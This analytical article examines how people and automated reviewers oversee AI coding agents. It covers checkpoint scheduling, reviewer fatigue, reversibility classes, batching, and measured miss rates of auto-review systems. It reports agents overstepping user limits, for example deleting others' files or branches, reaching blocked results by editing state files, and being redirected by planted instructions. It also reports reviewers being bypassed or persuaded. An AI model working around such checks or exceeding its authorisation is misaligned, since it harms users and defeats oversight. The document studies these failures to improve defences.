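| f | Time to tell the agent how to fix the mistake |
| r | Time for the agent to redo one step |
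| p₁, p₂, … | Each step's chance of success, if everything before it is right |
| P(i, j) | Chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right, found by multiplying their chances of success |
| F(m) | Chance that the first mistake is at step m, which is the chance that the steps before it are right times 1 − pₘ |
| V(j) | Expected time to finish from a verified step j with the best choice of later checks, which is zero once the person has verified the last step |

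The first term is the check itself. The second covers the case where everything is right and the agent carries on from step j. The sum covers each possible location of the first mistake. In each case the person inspects the steps up to the mistake, explains the fix, waits while the agent redoes the work, and continues from the last good step. This version uses the same times for every step, but Zhou and colleagues let them vary. They also leave f out when choosing checkpoints, because someone has to explain the fix no matter when the mistake is found.

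### Working backwards from the last step

V(j) depends on later steps, so the calculation starts at the end, where a check is compulsory, and moves back one step at a time. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step job in which c, d and r are all 1 and the last two steps each have a 0.85 chance of success.

If the person has verified step 4, only one step and one check remain:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)) = 1.3 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.53.

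V(4) is on both sides because a failed step 5 puts the job back at step 4, and the second attempt can fail too.

From step 3 there are two choices. With a check only at the end, the first mistake is at step 4 with a chance of 0.15 and at step 5 with a chance of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so

T(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53).

If this is the better choice, T(3, 5) is also V(3), and solving the equation gives about 2.39. With an extra check after step 4,

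T(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 2.39) ≈ 2.96.

Waiting until the end is quicker. The extra check adds an average of 0.85 units of confirmation time, because the final check follows directly only if the first one finds no mistake. It saves only 0.15 units of redoing and about 0.13 of diagnosis. It would save as much time as it adds if redoing a step took about five times as long as a check.

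The same calculation applies to the earlier steps, whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. In the published solution, an agent at step 2 stops again after step 3. But under the formula as printed, going straight to the end is faster, with an expected time of 3.22 instead of 3.67. The software behind the illustration may use a slightly different formula. The discrepancy doesn't affect the method, but a developer who wants to use it should recompute the schedule.

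In the researchers' simulations of a 16-step image-editing job, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step if each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end if each succeeds 99% of the time. If four steps in the middle are less reliable than the rest, the checks cluster around them.

A scheduler therefore needs confidence estimates that are well calibrated, so that it schedules the right number of checks, and that discriminate between riskier and safer steps, so that it puts the checks in the right places. An agent that put its chances of success at 99% when they were 70% would get one check when it needed about 16. Designers could replace the agent's own estimates with measured success rates for each kind of step, which Zhou and colleagues recommend taking from real use instead of benchmarks.

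### The test against checking only at the end

To test their schedules, the researchers asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played the cooking game. The jobs had 8, 12 and 16 steps, with assumed success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step. Each person supervised each kind of job twice, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Both versions had a mistake in the same place. A seventh trial contained no mistake, so people wouldn't always expect one.

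| | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| All jobs | 13.54% (229 s against 265 s) |
| Shopping | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 7.5% |
| Cooking game | 15.6% |
| Mistake early in the job | about 29% |
| Mistake in the middle | about 2% |
| Mistake late in the job | 4.5% more time |

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people had to think about only the most recent steps.

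The comparison shows that a few well-placed checks can be better than one late check. It can't show whether people who now answer a prompt for every command would be better off with fewer, because nobody in the experiment worked that way. The researchers only simulated that case. They placed checkpoints at random, with a fixed probability at each step, and varied the average frequency from about one check per job to one per step. Total time was longest at the extremes and shortest in between. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. When all the steps are about equally reliable, most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right number of checks.

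The saving in ordinary use is probably less than 13.54%. All the paired trials contained a mistake, but at the assumed success rates about a third of jobs would have none, and an intermediate check can only slow those jobs down.

The measured time also includes waiting for the agent to work, which took up 78% of each trial on average. Confirming took 13% and diagnosing 9%. Intermediate checks reduced the time spent waiting and diagnosing but increased the total time spent confirming. A developer who does other work while the agent runs loses little by waiting, and may lose more by being interrupted. Most participants (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow, but they had no other task to do during the trials.

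### What the schedule takes for granted

The formula assumes that a person who checks always gets the answer right. In the experiments described earlier, reviewers missed many errors, and an imperfect reviewer can make an extra check more or less valuable. In the last two steps of the example, 28% of runs contain a mistake. Ignoring any new mistakes made during repairs, the share of runs that end with an undetected mistake is as follows.

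| Checks | Catch rate per check | Runs that end with an undetected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| End only | 80% | 5.6% |
| After both steps, with a fresh chance to notice each time | 80% | 3.2% |
| After both steps, but the person overlooks the same mistakes twice | 80% | 5.6% |
| After both steps, with less care each time | 60% | 7.5% |

In the second row, two checks can catch a mistake at step 4, so the extra check prevents harm even though it takes more time than it saves. In the third, the screen doesn't show the mistake, so looking again doesn't help. In the last row, people take less care because they have more to check, and the extra check does harm. If adding a second check lowered the catch rate per check from 80% to below about 68%, one check would be safer.

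Better agents may make this problem worse, since people tend to miss rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how much AI output people can supervise, points out that the volume of work can also grow faster than accuracy. If applications to a review agency triple and better screening halves the error rate, 50% more harmful applications get through.

Another assumption is that the agent can redo any mistake. If step 4 deletes the only copy of a branch, a check right after that step is as useless as one at the end. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

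The formula also assumes that after one wrong step, every later step is wrong until someone intervenes. This fits a shopping list in which the agent has picked the wrong item, but it fits research tasks badly. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five open models answering hard questions by searching the web. On one of the three sets of questions, the agent openly dropped its line of search and tried another at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. The researchers found switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach", which missed about a quarter of them.

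These switches help explain why confidence was a poor guide during the run, since an agent's doubts about a search it is about to abandon have little bearing on how the whole job will turn out. Halfway through, none of the confidence measures had an average AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. At the end, the agent's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. Li and colleagues found that letting the agent finish, then restarting it if its final confidence was low, was more effective than intervening partway. That is sensible for web research, where a failed attempt wastes only time and computing, but it would be a bad way to manage an agent that deletes files.

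No experiment has yet tested, with people, a schedule that uses confidence during a run. Zhou and colleagues tested schedules on people but used a fixed success rate for each kind of job, while Li and colleagues tested confidence during a run without involving people.

### When asking more often catches less

The formula also leaves out what one check does to the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, makes that effect its subject. It reports a simulation in which no people took part. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score, allows those below a threshold, and sends (or escalates) the rest to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

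r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onward.

The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard to judge. Of these, 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Lowering the guard's threshold sends more actions to the reviewer.

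| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The guard should escalate enough to stop dangerous actions without using up the reviewer's attention on harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer is already past capacity and ten dangerous actions are still to come. If one more prompt lowers the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, the reviewer will catch 0.2 fewer of them on average. That prompt is worth sending only if it has at least a 20% chance of leading the reviewer to catch a dangerous action.

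Even when the reviewer gets tired, asking about fewer actions catches more dangerous ones only if the guard ranks actions well enough. With a capacity of 25, and dangerous actions spread evenly through the sequence, 125 tired reviews are equivalent to about 61 perfect ones, and 80 are equivalent to about 52. If the guard picked its 80 actions at random, the reviewer would catch about 34 dangerous actions, compared with 40 from reviewing all 125. Reviewing 80 is better only if more than 78% of them are dangerous, compared with 66% of the whole set. A guard that relied on the weaker confidence estimates in the earlier section could easily leave out dangerous actions.

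The percentages in the table are not predictions, because the author chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. The author was also the only person to label the actions; the reviewers whose moderate agreement the previous section mentioned were language models playing three characters. Dangerous actions were far more common than in ordinary work, and the simulated reviewer could not recover by taking a break. A fresh reviewer in the simulation makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands even early in their sessions.

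Assuming that the reviewer tires does matter, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the burden of reviewing an action against the expected harm of not reviewing it, and assumes that reviewers are perfect. Its formula recommends reviewing everything once the harm exceeds the burden. If reviewers tire, reviewing everything can let more harm through than reviewing selectively. A little evidence for selective review comes from work other than fatigue simulations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to detect covert misbehaviour, in which sending people selected cases improved detection by about 15% over sending them everything, at the same low false-alarm rate.

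An organisation could measure how workload affects its own reviewers' ability to catch errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the requests and comparing the number reviewers catch under a normal load with the number they catch when they have enough time. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's load. Beyond that limit, the system would slow down, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers, so that requests don't pile up for a reviewer who has stopped reading them.

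The number of questions an agent asks can also be limited. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a limit of one to three questions per customer-service task. Each question counted as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have found the answer itself. The limits reduced the total attention used by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task score they achieved with unlimited questions. Making the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the total by another 13%, with little further loss in task score.

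The study used simulated users, so it measures how well agents ration questions, not how people respond to being asked fewer. Its budget limited clarifying questions but exempted compulsory confirmations. An agent that can't ask a clarifying question has to guess. Limiting requests for permission is safe only if an agent that can't ask has to leave the action undone.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

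Salerno and colleagues propose showing reviewers whether an action can be undone. A program can also use that information to decide whether to ask for approval. A rule requiring approval for every unrecoverable deletion would have stopped the agents that deleted `.env.old`, however confident they were.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
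|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state, without anyone's help and before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
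| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

They applied these classes to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, with an extra rule that treats sending data out as irreversible once the agent has read something that could leak. This would have produced 1,904 approval requests. A much simpler rule, which requires approval for every change but none for reading, would have produced 1,895. Sorting by reversibility didn't reduce the number of prompts because the simple rule already allows harmless reading, and very few of the changes in these runs were clearly restorable.

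The new system did put some prompts in better places. In 29 runs, an attacker's hidden instructions had worked and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The new system would have prompted for approval of that action in all 29, compared with 18 under the simple rule. It would have covered the other 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A third rule, which required approval only for severe actions, would have reduced the prompts to 1,087 but covered only nine of the 29. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody answered the prompts.

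Other figures suggest that sorting could prevent far more stops. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million actions taken by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. An agent that stopped only for irreversible actions would therefore stop much less often than in the replayed runs, where it would have stopped for about 22% of actions. The gap has several likely causes. Waghmare and Sufi also ask about actions that are reversible but hard to reverse, and their runs involved tasks such as customer service, while nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering. Claude also judged each action in isolation, so it could have missed consequences that depended on what came before.

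The labels are hard to get right. One of the paper's two authors, with an AI's help, rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft labels on 75. In most of the disagreements, the author put the tool in a more serious class. The right class often depends on circumstances that one label for a whole tool can't capture. For example, closing a browser tab with an unsaved form lost the text in Safari, but reopening the tab recovered it in Chromium and Firefox.

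Undoing one change can also destroy another. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second person edit a different paragraph, and then restored the earlier saved copy, which erased both edits. Merging the versions preserved the second person's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict. In Git, the usual command for undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) removed a colleague's later commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

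An "undo" command is a weak reason to skip the approval prompt for changes to files that other people use. It is a better reason when the agent is working on a private copy, where the agent program can save the earlier state and confirm the save before acting.

### Asking about several actions at once

Batching collects several requests into one prompt, which saves time people lose switching between tasks. If reading a request takes 20 seconds and each interruption adds 20 seconds of refocusing, ten separate requests take 400 seconds and one batch of ten takes 220. With the other figures from the earlier example, the smallest loss that makes reading worthwhile falls from 83 minutes to 46.

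Batching requests doesn't shorten the reading, and the calculation holds only if people read the tenth request as carefully as the first. A long list with one button at the bottom might encourage them to skim. Zhang and colleagues count a question that bundles several requests as harder to answer, for a similar reason. IsolateGPT, a research system in the survey by Wang and colleagues, groups related actions while keeping each one visible. There seems to be no published test of whether people catch as many bad actions in a batch as one at a time.

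Batching might also help reviewers spot harm that spans several requests. A reviewer who saw the request to write invoice rows to `report.csv` next to the request to email that file would be more likely to spot the leak. But an agent often needs the result of one action before it can propose the next, so many harmful sequences could never appear in a single batch. Batching suits independent actions, such as deleting a list of branches.

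The agent also needs other work to do while requests build up. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the program saves a risky action with all its details and the agent moves on to another task. When the person approves, the program carries out that exact action. This stops the agent from changing the action after approval, but the situation can still change while the request waits. A branch that was unused when the agent asked to delete it may contain a colleague's new work an hour later, so the program should check again before it acts.

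Batching also makes the software more complicated, and mistakes in it can defeat the review. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports tests of reviewing calls in batches and of reviewing each call at the point where it runs. Both methods worked when calls followed the program's normal route. In six workflows, an add-on bypassed that route and sent calls straight to the tools. Batched review failed in four of them. Three calls ran before anyone had been asked, and one ran after the reviewer had refused it. Reviewing each call separately worked in all six.

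## What happens when software takes over routine approvals

A scheduler chooses when to interrupt people but leaves the judgement to them, whereas an automated reviewer makes most of the judgements itself. Auto mode, the reviewer in Anthropic's Claude Code, stopped far more planted commands than the 1,053 paid testers did. That result does not show how often auto mode blocks harmless actions, or how it handles requests that leave the user's wishes unclear.

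### The route through auto mode

Anthropic describes a series of stages, and most actions never get past the first two.

| Stage | What it covers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | Reading and searching files, and anything that a narrow allow-rule covers | The action runs |
| Edits inside the project | Changes to files in the folder the agent is working on | The action runs |
| Fast filter | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and files outside the project | A one-word decision to allow or stop |
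| Slower reasoning | Whatever the filter stops | The action runs, or the agent gets a refusal with a reason |
| Return to the person | Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | Manual approval resumes |

In the "clean up old branches" example, the agent's delete command is a shell command, so it goes to the fast filter, which has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks it, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Auto mode should refuse, because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. The agent then receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask about the others.

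Anthropic's auto mode lets edits inside the project through because people can review them later with version control. But it suspends broad allow-rules, such as one that lets the agent run every Python command, because they would bypass the reviewer. For the many users who had written such rules, switching to auto mode restores a check they had turned off.

The reviewer has more than 20 default rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, weakening security or skipping a required review. Users can change the rules and list the services they trust. By August 2026, Anthropic had added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the organisation. The reviewer should never approve these, even on request, so a user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

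### Ignoring what the agent says about itself

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the agent's comments, because an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision by claiming that the user had already agreed, or that a branch was definitely its own. It also removes tool output, where outsiders could plant instructions.

A confidence flag could count in favour of the actions that most need a second opinion, since an agent that oversteps may have no doubts. When Anthropic gave the reviewer the agent's comments and the tool output, the reviewer got worse at catching overreaching actions. The test added both at once, so it can't show that the comments caused the decline. A bare percentage might also be less persuasive than a paragraph of reasons.

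Without this material, when a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. Seeing the agent admit that it had guessed would help. Auto mode instead treats any target that the user didn't name as doubtful, which should catch the guess but will also block some correct choices.

### How much 52 cases can settle

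In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates measured on 10,000 harmless actions and 52 harmful ones, all of them real. The harmless actions were tool calls by its employees, and the harmful ones were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 2.9 |
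| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 3.6 |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The rise in d′, calculated here from Anthropic's rates, suggests that the stage is also better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and isn't just approving more actions.

A miss rate of 17% means about nine misses in 52. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be half the reported one or nearly double. The sample is also too small to show which kinds of overreach are hardest to catch. If ten of the cases involved credentials and the reviewer caught all ten, its true miss rate for credentials could still be as high as 26%. Showing that a rival reviewer with a 10% miss rate was better would require about 370 cases for each reviewer.

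The results have two other problems that a larger sample would not fix. The 52 actions are only the ones somebody noticed, so subtler ones may be missing. Anthropic also adjusted the fast filter using these same cases, so the filter probably does better on them than it would on new ones.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate rests on much more data, although all of it comes from one company's employees. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, most of auto mode's blocks would be mistaken, with about 40 wrong blocks and eight correct ones in every 10,000 actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business-software company, include a refusal, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would also have a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

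In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic has not found a change to the instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefits. It describes auto mode as a large improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

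### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found unrequested harm at that level or above in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level.

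However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts on Anthropic's website, quotes a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Suppose that, in either mode, serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions. If 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged auto mode sessions involved live systems, the rates of serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Such a large difference in the kind of work is possible.

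The bias could also run the other way, because auto mode sessions may be longer and give the agent more chances to do harm.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the percentages depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. If each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would again be 6.3% and 2.4%. And because many users had broad allow-rules, some harmful commands in the "manual" sessions may have run without a prompt. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but it can't show how much harm the mode itself prevents. The August change of default is a better test because it moved many users who had not chosen a mode themselves.

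Outside testers have also attacked auto mode deliberately, and Anthropic says it strengthened the reviewer in response.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

An independent test published in April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues), found a far higher miss rate. The team created AmPermBench, a set of 128 software-operations tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the limits are not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond those limits.

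Part of the difference arises because auto mode doesn't review file edits inside the project, which made up 37% of the 253 actions that changed something. When agents couldn't find the expected command for deleting old files, they often got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. But auto mode also missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it did review, and blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

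The main reason is the choice of cases. A person had recognised each of Anthropic's 52 actions as overreach, while AmPermBench's tasks omit information by design. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 of which broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit.

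Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | Missed with limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

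Both kinds of error fell, so the reviewers had become better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones, as well as stricter. With the original requests, Claude Code's reviewer had blocked both at about the same rate. It was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three passes.

Switching to stronger models did not reliably help, nor did giving reviewers the tool output without stating the limits. Once the researchers stated the limits, adding tool output reduced misses from 9% to 2% in a test of nine models. Auto mode's policy of ignoring tool output may therefore be a bigger drawback when the user has given clear rules, because the reviewer has the rule but not the output showing whose file the agent is deleting. In one run, Codex's reviewer also rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them,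 usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

The limits came from the answer key, so these results show what reviewers can do when users state their wishes perfectly. Stating the limits also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. A sentence about whose files to delete would have prevented the problem before any reviewer had to catch it. The study had no human reviewers, but the person who made the request would usually know whose files they meant.

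A command can cause harm even when the user asked for exactly that command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such commands that auto mode allowed: a deployment program that also overwrote source code and a database update that also deleted three tables. Another automated reviewer blocked both after receiving a short report of what each command did in a sandbox. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the reports. These two cases were selected, so they don't show how often auto mode makes this mistake. Sandbox reports could also help people judge opaque commands such as `cargo build`.

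### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as an option. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan. A project's settings file can't switch a user into auto mode. In late October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would adopt the same default on individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

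OpenAI released a similar option for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in a sandbox without review. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval in manual mode, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

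This reviewer approves 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, but it refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach in a separate test. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled the reviewer in tests, and that harmful actions inside the sandbox are never sent to it.

The coding tool Cursor has made its version the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, explain that its reviewer can open files before deciding, such as a script that a command would run. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions it catches.

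### Predicting what a user would allow

These reviewers apply general rules to a particular request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues instead tried to learn each person's preferences. They asked 205 people whether an assistant could share pieces of personal information in imagined situations. Their system gives a language model some of a person's earlier decisions as examples, then combines the model's prediction with the choices of people who answered similarly.

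The system's predictions matched people's decisions 85.1% of the time. Using only its most confident predictions raised this to 94.4% but left many requests undecided. When the system had no history for a person, accuracy was 66.9%.

This is a more promising use of confidence than asking an agent whether its action is right, because the estimate is about what the user would permit. A program could act on the confident predictions and ask the user about the rest. But the study covers data sharing, not shell commands, and overall accuracy treats sharing something private and withholding something harmless as equal errors. Many participants also gave more or less permission than was appropriate, and a system that predicted their decisions perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

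Salerno and colleagues' warning about learning from careless clicks applies to *Hedwig* (2026), a coding agent that uses past approvals to decide when to check in. In a test with simulated users, the agent inferred that one who approved 95% of requests preferred fewer check-ins, and it skipped approval for low-risk plans. Hedwig keeps its checks on security-sensitive files whatever the user prefers.

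### What people do instead of approving

In usage data from before auto mode, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of those sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does after each message), up from 5% among newer users.

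Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if people watched no more closely, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with preventing harm. The most common were to supply missing context or a correction (32%) and to stop Claude when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These users were paying attention to the work, but the data don't show that they would have caught a dangerous command before it ran.

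People also concentrate on different decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, attributes to the person about 70% of decisions about what to do, but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions on average. Knowledge of the subject seems to help when things go wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in success confirmed by the record, compared with 4% of those with novices. A model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, so the two ratings may not be fully independent.

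Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article don't let auto mode approve everything. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses it for all his own code, but approves the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are hand-picked customers in a marketing article, but their choices are sensible, since nobody can fully take back a message once someone has read it.

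### Whether overseers lose their skill

If people intervene only in difficult cases, they need to stay good at judging them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people won't, because "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". As automation does more of the work, operators get less practice and know less about what is happening, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

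Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen with agents. People who delegate a task stop gathering evidence and weighing alternatives for themselves. They fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passes its tests, and newcomers may never learn the work well enough to supervise it. The agents could then get worse too. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval even more likely.

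Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence for skill loss from other uses of AI and automation, and from developers' accounts of their own work. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that programmers forget how to spot a dangerous command. The training loop is a prediction, and they cite no direct test of it, such as a study that follows people who supervise agents for months and measures how well they judge actions without help.

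They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as the plan unfolds. Better explanations may not solve the problem either, they argue, because explanations can mislead and using them requires the skills that people are losing. These replies show only that adaptation isn't guaranteed.

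The argument doesn't clearly favour manual approval over auto mode. Clicking "yes" on 100 test runs gives a developer little practice in judging commands, so a developer who stops doing it probably loses little skill. Handing over the programming itself threatens skill more, and developers do that in either mode. But auto mode makes it easier to leave an agent alone for hours, and a developer who then returns to a blocked action may not know what led to it.

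Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people should regularly do some of their work without AI, take breaks, and rotate between tasks. They also suggest that organisations could use the planted errors people miss to decide who needs a rest or more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results.

### Whether people read rarer prompts more carefully

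The case for leaving only difficult decisions to people depends on people taking more care over them. No published experiment seems to test this for agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor report how rarely their automated reviewers interrupt people, but not how well people make the remaining decisions.

In theory, reviewers should do better when they see only the actions that auto mode blocks. If one action in 100 is harmful and auto mode has its March error rates, about two-thirds of the blocked actions are harmful. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who follows the earlier rule for making as few mistakes as possible would then refuse about nine in ten of the harmful actions among those blocked, compared with one in ten when reviewing every action. This assumes that the reviewer notices things that auto mode doesn't. The reviewer also never sees the harmful actions that auto mode allows.

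The evidence is indirect and mixed. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, but plans are not only rarer than commands; they also differ in other ways. In Ancker's study, clinicians accepted a larger share of reminders when they received fewer. In Yan's experiment, however, people who had set rules in advance saw fewer prompts and approved more of the unrequested actions. People who know that software has already checked most actions might become less careful in the same way.

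Researchers could use Anthropic's method of planting a dangerous command to test whether people catch more such commands when software handles routine approvals. They would randomly assign testers to see either every prompt or only the few that an automated reviewer referred to them, then give both groups the same dangerous and harmless commands. About 100 testers in each group would be enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 30%.
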